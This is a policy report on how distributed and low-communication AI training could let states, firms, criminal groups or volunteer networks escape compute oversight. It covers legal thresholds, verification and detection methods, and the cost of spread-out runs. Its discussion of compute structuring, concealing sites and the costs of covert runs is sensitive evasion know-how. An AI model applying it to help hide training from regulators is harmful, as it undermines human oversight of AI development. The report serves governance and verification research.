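# Which actors could use distributed training to escape compute oversight

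## Compute oversight, distributed training and the actors compared

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding a large body of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each portion. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the most capable models have tended to be those trained with the most computation. In compute oversight, a government or treaty body relies on this link to track AI development through the chips and computation that developers use. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and many rules apply only when a training run passes a set total, such as 10^25 FLOP.

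Compute oversight is easiest when a training run takes place in one very large data centre. Distributed training spreads the run over several distant sites, each smaller and less conspicuous. Whether this helps an actor escape oversight depends on which chips it starts with and which authorities it answers to, and these differ between governments, cloud companies, criminal groups and hobbyist clubs.

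### Why chips are a handle for oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for overseeing chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Computing hardware is easier to control for four reasons: outsiders can detect it, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity; suppliers can deny it to a buyer; operators can measure and report how much of it a run uses; and few companies make it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet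 lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The paper also notes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

Distributed training affects these properties unequally. A run over ten sites needs at least as many chips as the same run at one site, and the same few companies make them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, therefore expect export controls to stay relevant. Distribution weakens detection most, but it also makes measurement harder, because somebody has to add up the sites' totals. Measurement was already weak. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

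Part of the gap is deliberate. To limit the risks to privacy and other values, Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from oversight. That is sensible as long as small clusters can do only small-scale work, but new training methods put that assumption in doubt.

### Duties on models and duties on clusters

A law can impose duties on the developer of a model or on the owner or operator of a cluster of chips. The developer's duties depend on the total computation that went into the model, wherever it took place. The owner or operator's duties depend on how many chips are joined together, whatever they are used for.

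The table below lists the main thresholds for models. For the last column, we assume 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre AI chip, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues also assume.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status in December 2026 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notification and risk assessment | In force | About 4 months |
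| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports; further duties for large developers | In force | Just over 3 years |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked | Just over 3 years |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked | About 28 hours |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty draft | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal | About 12 days |
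| Same draft, further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Proposal | About 28 hours |
| Same draft | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | Proposal | About 3 hours |

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model below that threshold in the same class because of its capabilities or impact, so a developer who hid some of the computation could still face the same duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's powers to evaluate models,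 restrict access to them and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains a lower guide figure of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

The 10^25 figure may not last. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, left it unchanged, but the Commission can change it without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments had urged. Raising the figure would free some developers from the duty and so remove one of their reasons to evade oversight.

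California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its 10^26-operation threshold counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by calling the later work something other than training. The law also applies before a model is finished. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, though most of the obligations fall only on large developers. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the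 Frontier* (2026). The state laws face federal resistance from a Justice Department task force that targets California's AI legislation, among others, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set thresholds for clusters as well as models. According to Ansari, a cluster met the threshold if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 Gbit/s. That speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. The networking condition matters more for distributed training, because sites connected by ordinary internet links would not have met it, however many chips they had in total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

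Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, would go much further. Their draft treaty would require a coalition led by the United States and China to register every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days, each party would move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and admit inspectors. The limit of 16 follows from the treaty's training thresholds. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a single unregistered cluster could do monitored work but would be too slow to be much use for banned work. Few hobbyists own that many chips. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcement becomes harder as the permitted size falls. They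 think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

The treaty's drafters had distributed training in mind. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines together exceed 25 Gbit/s, or if their owners network them to perform a workload together. A limit on combined chip memory applies alongside the limit on speed. Parties may not break up a cluster to avoid registering it, and a separate article restricts research into distributed methods that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities. Under the treaty's terms, then, splitting a training run does not exempt it, but the separate parts would be difficult to find. The treaty is also a long way from adoption, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

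### How low-communication training works

Developers usually speed up training by copying the model. Each group of chips holds a full copy, processes its own share of the data, and then exchanges its adjustments with the other groups so that all the copies match before the next step. These exchanges are large and frequent. They take a tolerable amount of time over the special cabling inside a data centre, but over the internet they take up nearly all of the training time. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, each step needs 4 seconds of computing and each exchange needs 60, so chips that exchange after every step spend about 94 percent of their time waiting.

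Low-communication training makes the exchange rare. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contact. The sites then merge what their copies have learned into one new model, and each resumes training from it. Waiting longer between exchanges does not work well alone, because the copies drift apart. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, deals with the drift by using two optimisers (procedures that turn errors into changes to the weights), one at each site and another for the merger. With a merger every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, the chips in the example compute for more than 97 percent of the time. Training still needs as much computation as before. In the basic version, every site must also hold a complete copy of the model, which sets a minimum size for a useful site and helps explain why the treaty draft limits memory as well as speed.

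### Distributed training, decentralised training and compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates a run across physically distant pools of chips, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and no central body coordinates the work. Other writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, which shows that a leading model can be trained at more than one site. These cases are weaker evidence that training works over slow links, because neither company has published the distances involved, and firms of that size may be able to use spare long-distance fibre. Evidence for training over ordinary internet connections comes from start-ups. By mid-2025 Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models of around 10 billion parameters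 (a parameter is one adjustable number in the network) using chips on different continents. Those models scored below others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues point out that their makers mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. They also cite later work in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew, and in some settings beat the conventional method.

None of the start-ups' systems was fully decentralised at that point, but several developers are aiming for full decentralisation, which would make oversight harder. A distributed run has an owner, whom an authority can inspect, fine or order to stop. But in a peer-to-peer network, newcomers join without anyone's approval and the remaining machines reorganise themselves when one drops out, so an authority could not stop the run by switching off one contributor's computer.

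Low-communication methods also make compute structuring easier. This means splitting a run among providers or sites so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, much as a money launderer splits a large deposit into small ones. Duties that attach to the model still apply. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so a developer that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP spread across five cloud companies must still report it. But structuring keeps each company from noticing the run, because each sees only a modest customer. Cloud providers can recognise training on their own machines, and Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The accuracy falls when the work spans several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to fool them. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a split run by pooling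 their records, but are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt one.

### The four groups and the questions to ask of each

States, large firms, well-funded non-state groups and volunteer networks could all use distributed training. How much each would gain depends on which chips it can get, what oversight it is under, and why it would want to evade that oversight. Distribution helps only when all three factors favor it. A company with plenty of chips but no rule to escape gains no useful concealment from spreading them out, nor does distribution help a group that has strong reasons to hide but too few chips to approach any threshold.

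States can own chips, buy them abroad or rent them. Domestic AI law only weakly constrains the government that writes it, so the most important oversight of a state comes from a treaty or a rival's export controls. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects and countries that never join among the ways their agreement might fail.

Large firms hold many of the chips, and the EU and Californian duties are aimed mainly at them. These firms already train across several sites to get enough electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and a company may find that much power easier to obtain in several places than in one. A multi-site run by a large firm is therefore not evidence that the firm is hiding it.

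The well-funded non-state groups are terrorist, criminal and extremist organisations that would have to buy, rent or steal their computing power. For most of them, police and intelligence services are a more immediate threat than any AI regulator. Ansari places them between commercial actors and nation-states in a ranking of adversaries.

That ranking doesn't separately list volunteers, who pool many small contributions and mostly work in the open. Kryś and colleagues describe their aim as collectively owned, openly available models that offset the dominance of the largest companies. Such a network might escape oversight even if its members don't intend it to, because none of them needs to own a cluster large enough to register, and there may be no single developer who knows the total compute and has a duty to report it.

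## Four views on who gains from distributed training

Writers on AI governance disagree about which of these groups distributed training would help most, partly because some have in mind a government that watches companies on its own soil and others a treaty under which rival powers check on each other. The four main positions are that distribution matters mainly for non-state actors, that it matters for states as well, that who owns the chips matters more than where they are, and that open networks limit what regulation can reach.

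### Distribution matters mainly below state level

Nobody appears to have defended this position outright in print, but it can be pieced together from the literature on verifying AI agreements, most of which was written to answer other questions.

Distributed training is useful to an actor that cannot hide a large site. A state often can, because it can build on guarded land, close its airspace, prosecute employees who talk, and draw power from a grid whose records it controls. Spreading a run over many small sites also wastes some of the computation, partly because a small site may lack the memory for a model of the best size. A state with plenty of chips and a secure site would therefore gain little by spreading them out. A private group has no territory or secrecy law to rely on, so small sites may be the only kind it can hide.

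Each half of this argument has some published support. Parshall (2026) warns in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that satellites can easily pick out a single large data centre, but that a run spread over hundreds of small sites might allow covert training by "private but well-funded actors". Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that states are the actors most likely to operate large concealed facilities, and that a state can refuse to let surveillance aircraft fly over.

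Adding sites also adds people who might report the run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that a small team inside one secure facility could in principle carry out a centralised run, whereas a distributed run needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at every site. For a network of about 130 small sites, Parshall estimates that repairs alone would occupy one or two technicians full time, not counting the electricians, internet providers and others who might notice an unusual installation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs the treaty's drafters, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that no operator with tens of thousands of sites could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. A state can at least vet and isolate its staff, and Rahman notes that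 one country's whistleblower programme cannot easily reach insiders at another country's projects.

Electricity records give a state a further advantage. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kW, around 20 times the average load of an American household, and that a utility could almost always spot such a cluster if the cluster had its own meter. This method requires trustworthy grid data. A government has such data for its own territory, but a foreign verifier would have to rely on figures from the state it suspects. Governments also have reason to help one another against private groups. Lawfare, a national-security publication, observes that many countries want to keep chips away from criminal networks and terrorist groups, and that no country can do so alone.

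These last points also count against the position. If a government can find 16 chips from electricity records, distribution gives a private group less cover than it first seems to. A defender of the position could still make the more modest claim that distribution improves a private group's chances more than a state's.

### Distribution matters for states too

The opposing view is that a state that wants to cheat on a treaty has to split its computing across smaller sites to hide it from foreign verifiers, whatever advantages the state has at home. This view relies on Rahman's claim that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it takes up too much space and uses too much power.

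In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an AI agreement. They assume that the likely cheats are well-resourced states. Suppose a prohibited run needs 100,000 H100s. If it has to take place at one site, the verifier only needs to look for sites of that size, which are probably detectable. If 20 sites with 5,000 chips each can do the same work, the verifier has to find and check every site with 5,000 chips. Each such site needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide it if the state already had the chips. They also do not expect the inefficiency of splitting a run to deter a state. They say a state could easily afford a run that cost 30 percent more, though they give that figure as an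 illustration, not an estimate.

They conclude that even small progress in distributed training could force verifiers into very invasive monitoring. Most data centres do no AI work, and in 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's power consumption. Inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized site would spend most of their time in buildings with no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks. States might refuse an agreement on those terms. Distributed training could therefore weaken a treaty even if no state used it to cheat, because each party would still need assurance that the others were not doing so. Monitoring might have to extend to clusters near the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

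For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. They think monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where developers are less determined to deceive. They therefore see distributed training as a bigger problem between states than within one, which is nearly the opposite of the sub-state view.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set a similarly demanding standard. Their verification scheme has to work against states determined to conceal violations, and it has to rule out both hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". It relies mainly on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. They note that the value of whistleblowers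 depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A state that distributes a training run needs more accomplices, but it may still be better placed than a private group to keep them loyal.

### Ownership matters more than location

In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 Transformer article, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say fears that distributed training will undermine compute oversight are overstated. They argue that the number of data centres may grow, but only around a dozen companies own enough of them to train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. A regulator can monitor that many companies regardless of how many sites each one has.

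Oversight could rely largely on information that already exists. Governments could track companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers record how heavily each customer uses their machines and how much data passes between those machines, so they know who is renting on a large scale. Sharing these records would help expose compute structuring.

The article adds that secret construction is unlikely, since money, suitable sites and chips are all scarce, and sites small enough to hide would still need large new fibre-optic links between them. The point about fibre is now weak. Rahman describes a 2026 run, Covenant-72B, that trained a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet while its chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. That model was still far smaller than the leading ones, but the run makes fibre construction an unreliable sign for regulators to look for. The argument from ownership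 still holds, because a run without new cables needs the chips.

Kryś and colleagues give another reason to expect the number of leading developers to stay small. Large firms can quickly adopt any technique that improves decentralised training, and they can afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. On this view, distribution greatly benefits the largest firms by letting them get around local power shortages, but it doesn't give them much secrecy.

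The length of the list depends on what the regulator wants to control. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies. A regulator concerned only with the next leading model can probably ignore most of these chips, but a treaty body that registers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must account for them.

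The Transformer article adds a caveat about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and adjusts its weights accordingly. Reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges between chips than earlier stages of training, so developers who devote more of their computation to it may have less need for the large facilities that now make them easy to monitor.

Heim also co-authored Baker and colleagues' report. The two positions are compatible because a government can order a dozen companies to hand over their records, but a treaty verifier can't order a rival state to do the same.

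### Open networks limit what regulation can reach

In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla considers the smallest contributors, thousands of small data centres and individuals who could pool their spare computing power for a larger run than any could manage alone. Sevilla concludes that such networks could technically train a frontier-scale model but probably won't gather enough chips to do so this decade. Their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading models, although the computation they used was growing roughly 20-fold a year. Sevilla still argues that these projects limit which models a government can effectively regulate, at least where enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres.

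Suppose a government requires a licence to train any model above a certain size. If an open network can train a model of that size and publish the weights, companies will have to apply for licences while anybody can download an equivalent. The requirement is then effective only for models larger than open networks can train, and that limit rises as the networks grow. This problem begins once the networks reach the threshold, even if they are still behind the frontier, and some thresholds are low. By the time Sevilla wrote, open runs had passed the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty draft would require prior approval, and Covenant-72B later used about half the computation at which the draft would ban training.

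Opinion about the technology has shifted quickly. Earlier in 2025, Ege Erdil, another Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Sevilla reviewed the newer methods for exchanging less data and judged that bandwidth would not limit the size of open runs soon, but many of those methods had not been tested at scale or in combination.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reached a related conclusion in late 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He argues that lawmakers cannot keep a compute threshold in the right place. Computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches more small developers every year. If lawmakers raise it, they miss small models that have become as capable as the old large ones. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it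 on key benchmarks.

A published threshold also gives evaders a figure to stay below. California's SB 1047, which the governor had recently vetoed, would have made data centres verify the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a model the bill covered. A customer who wanted to avoid the check would know to divide the work. Ball was unsure whether anyone could split a run between data centres with different owners, and thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely.

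Ball expected the methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI research would benefit from them. Large companies could pool their facilities, universities and start-ups could share chips, and Chinese developers could get more out of the hardware available to them under US export controls. Most of these users would not be trying to avoid oversight, which would make it hard to win support for restrictions on the research like those in the treaty draft. Ball warned that attempts at control could lead to something like the "War on Drugs", with governments driving AI development out of sight and losing influence over it.

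Others share the underlying worry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *DeepMind makes distributed training better* (2025) that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by monitoring large data centres and cloud services, and that loose federations of computers could prove this wrong. According to Ansari, the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller goes further, regarding AI compute as "just distributed computing" and arguing that a government could regulate it as a general capability only by controlling all the infrastructure it runs on, which is unrealistic at best. This seems too strong, because a regulator doesn't need to control every computer if the models it worries about still require many thousands of chips that only a few factories can make.

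The limit that Sevilla describes may also be less serious than it sounds. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and people develop adequate defences in the meantime. Today's open networks also mostly have identifiable companies behind them, such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which a regulator can approach as it would any other company.

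### The cruxes

The cost of distributing a run matters most to actors that could also train at a single site. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over fairly ordinary internet links would cost about three times as much as the same run in one place. If the extra cost for a state with larger sites is nearer to 30 percent, the state could distribute a run as a precaution even when it was fairly confident of hiding a single site. At three times the cost, the additional chips might attract more attention than the state would avoid by using small sites.

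Who gains also depends on whether the rules bind states. Without a treaty or export controls, a state has little to evade, however well distributed training works.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out a hidden one if its owner makes a deliberate effort. Rahman makes the stronger claim that nobody can conceal a frontier-scale data centre. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right to leave this possibility open, a state with good security might never need to distribute its training.

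That reasoning applies to a state that already has its chips. A state under export controls may have to assemble its computing power from older stock, small purchases and rented machines in several countries. Low-communication training would let it use these together, which would help even if it could hide perfectly. The sub-state view is weakest here because it treats distribution only as a way to hide.

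Large firms have the chips and the engineers, so their decision depends on what they stand to lose. Ball was not very worried that OpenAI or its main competitors would hide their compute under the market conditions of 2024. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes evasion unattractive to developers for now, but that they might pay it if regulation became a serious obstacle. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would be such an obstacle, but a duty to notify the European Commission probably is not.

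Small actors' prospects depend on how much computing power they can gather. Sevilla expects chips to be a tighter constraint than bandwidth. Volunteers can publicly appeal for contributors and start-ups can pay them, but a terrorist or criminal group that did either would risk exposing itself. The rapid growth of open networks is therefore only weak evidence that a covert group could grow in the same way.

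## What a large training run costs, in one place and spread out

The price of a training run depends mainly on how many hours of chip time it takes. To find that number, divide the run's total FLOP by the work one chip does in an hour:

chip-hours = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is how many operations the chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is below one because chips spend some time fetching data or waiting for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

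An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

### The price list

The table repeats the calculation for four sizes of run, at $2 an hour and at two market prices from October 2026.

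| Training run | Chip-hours | At $2 | At $2.74 (completed rentals) | At $3.53 (median advertised) | H100s to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 | 32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 million | $1.9 million | $2.45 million | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $19 million | $24.5 million | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $190 million | $245 million | 32,000 |

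Two dollars an hour is now too low for an H100, because rents rose in 2026 even though the chip is several years old. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October, an index of completed rentals at specialised AI cloud companies was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The completed rentals are probably the better guide to what a large customer pays.

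The cost of a run also depends heavily on the supplier. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists rates from $1.49 per GPU-hour on Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. At those rates, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million on Vast.ai and $48 million on Azure, though few customers could get thousands of chips at the lowest rate.

The latest reports on the GPU rental market conflict. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents were still rising that week. It also put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour, about three and a half times the H100's October price. Nvidia rates the B200 at a little over twice the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic,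 so a renter who can accept a slower chip gets more computation per dollar from the H100.

Money doesn't guarantee access to chips either. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 every type of chip was sold out for on-demand rental, and customers who had capacity would not give it up. In such a market, an actor that can combine a few hundred chips from each of several providers has an advantage over one that needs 3,200 in one building, whether or not it is trying to escape oversight.

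An actor that cannot risk renting chips has to buy them, which takes far more money upfront. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimates that a site of about one gigawatt would cost $30 billion. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws between 1.2 and 1.6 kW, so at the same cost per watt, 3,200 of them would cost between $115 million and $155 million. That is at least six times the rent for one run of 10^25 FLOP, although the owner can use the chips again.

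The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues instead assume that an H100 runs at half its peak 8-bit speed, which is two and a half times the work per hour that the table assumes. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7.6 million at October's completed-rental price. Keeping 8-bit training stable takes more skill, so the table is closer to what a less expert group would pay.

The other is the 90 days. Over a full year, 800 chips can do the work that 3,200 do in 90 days, for about the same rent. Companies have a reason to avoid very long runs, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI has estimated the longest run worth doing from trends in hardware, algorithms and budgets, and found that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. A group that only wants a particular capability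 and isn't racing anyone could accept a much longer run. It would need fewer chips, but would have to keep them hidden for longer.

### How much computation spreading wastes

When training is spread across distant sites, chips sit idle for some of the time while the sites exchange updates. During INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run organised by Prime Intellect, the machines trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, according to Sevilla. That added about 18 percent to the chip-hours. Newer methods send updates while training continues, which can avoid much of this delay.

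The sites' copies of the model also drift apart, which is a more persistent problem. DiLoCo's second optimiser does not fully correct this drift, so the merged model learns less from each operation and needs more training to compensate.

Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google measured this loss for DiLoCo in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both conventionally and with 1, 2, 4 or 8 separate copies that merged every 30 steps. Each model saw about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They searched for the best training settings in every case and compared the models' error in predicting text they had not seen.

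With 8 copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in conventional training for the smallest model, but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. Two copies did slightly better than conventional training at that size. The team then tested 4-billion and 10-billion-parameter models, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. At 10 billion, the loss was 0.19 percent lower than in conventional training with two copies and 0.29 percent higher with four. The team did not train either of these larger models with 8 copies.

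Sevilla translates these losses into computation. Going from 1 site to 8 is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so matching the original model takes about 1.5 times as much. Sevilla estimates that 10,000 sites would "naively" need 6 times as much, which is the result if each eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computation by 1.5. At $2.74 an hour, matching a single-site run of 10^25 FLOP would then cost about $29 million over 8 sites and $114 million over 10,000.

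The curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results gives similar answers. In it, loss falls with model size raised to the power 0.0985 and rises with the number of copies raised to the power 0.0116. To cancel the effect of M copies, the model has to be larger by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985). Because the training data grows in proportion to the model, computation grows by the square of that factor, to about 1.6 times as much for 8 copies and nearly 9 times as much for 10,000.

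Both estimates for 10,000 sites go far beyond the experiments, which tested at most 8 copies. The largest model trained with 8 copies took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^25. Even the 10-billion-parameter models took only about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The true penalty may be lower. With eight copies, the loss at 2.4 billion parameters was 1.1 percent higher than with conventional training, which corresponds to roughly a quarter more computation. The gap at 35 million parameters corresponds to more than double the computation. If the improvement continued, training a very large model across eight sites might need almost no extra computation. This is less certain because the team's separate curve for four copies predicted that they would beat conventional training at 10 billion parameters, but they did slightly worse. Settings tuned at that size might have closed the gap.

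The penalty could also be well above 6 with thousands of sites. The best batch size, meaning the amount of data all sites together process in one step, grew only with about the cube root of the number of copies. If that trend held up to 10,000 sites, each site would have about a hundredth of the work per step that it would have with 8 sites, which may be too little to keep its chips busy.

The extrapolation is short enough to be useful for a moderate number of sites. Multiplying the penalty by 1.5 for each eightfold increase in the number of sites gives about 1.8 for the 20 sites in Scher and Thiergart's example, which is between their illustrative 1.3 and Rahman's estimate of 3.

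The penalty also makes legal thresholds tighter for anyone who spreads out a run, because the rules count the computation a developer actually uses. If the sixfold penalty is right, a group that trains over 10,000 sites and stops just below the treaty draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP will get a model about as good as one trained in a single place with 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

### What Decoupled DiLoCo changed

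In the original DiLoCo, every site had to reach the merging step before any could continue, so one slow or broken site delayed all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each site trains without stopping and sends pieces of its model to a central coordinator. The coordinator waits briefly, combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends the result back. When a failed site returns, it can copy a recent version of the model from another site.

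The Google team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so one failed about every 30 seconds. Conventional training, with software that could continue on the remaining chips, used 58 percent of its capacity for useful work. Decoupled training over 8 groups used 88 percent. A developer renting the chips would therefore pay for 1.7 chip-hours to get one useful chip-hour with conventional training, and 1.1 with decoupled training.

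Few actors that want to avoid oversight will have a million chips. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 3,200 would lose a chip about every three hours, which conventional software could handle with fairly little overhead. A small actor gains more from using poor or irregular hardware. The team combined two generations of Google's own chips whose speeds differed by 18 percent, then added random variation. When every group of chips had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. Letting groups continue without waiting raised that to 100 percent with no clear loss of quality.

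In another test, the team made four times the usual number of groups available intermittently. This cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for the conventional method. An actor that can use old chips, or chips that are available only at night, can choose from more sellers and look for the lowest price.

The effect on the efficiency penalty is harder to judge. With 8 groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about the same on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text questions, against 70.1 for the conventional version. This suggests that a penalty of 1.5 times is too pessimistic for 8 sites, at least for models trained on plenty of data. However, test averages are less sensitive than loss, and noise in the scores could easily hide a one percent difference in loss.

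Training with 16 groups, the most the team tried, gave slightly worse results. In a 2-billion-parameter model without simulated failures, the average score on image questions was 33.6, against 37.6 with 8 groups. This is partly because the changes that different groups compute for the model point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of 16 of them is about a quarter as long as each one. The team got better results by averaging the lengths and directions separately, and expects larger models and more data to narrow the remaining gap.

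None of this work tested training across thousands of small sites run by strangers. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, all controlled by one company. So the sixfold figure for 10,000 sites is as uncertain as before.

### What the formula leaves out

Chip rent covers only one successful run by people who already know how to do it. Staff costs barely change with the size of the run, so they matter most for small runs. Ten engineers at $300,000 each for a year would add $3 million, which is less than 2 percent of the price of a 10^26 FLOP run but more than the entire chip rent for a 10^24 FLOP run.

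The data requirement grows more slowly than the computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 billion parameters on nearly 6 trillion tokens. Open text collections provide much of this data for free, and Charles and colleagues used two of them. Specialised data, such as unpublished laboratory results, may be much harder to get, whatever the price.

A group that abandons a training run halfway and starts again pays for one and a half runs. Most developers reduce this risk with smaller trial runs, which also cost money. Charles and colleagues, for example, trained many versions of each small model before they could predict good settings for the large ones. A newcomer can use published results like theirs to skip some trials, but it still has to notice when a run is going wrong and work out why. Spreading the run makes this harder, because the cause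 may be a machine on another continent.

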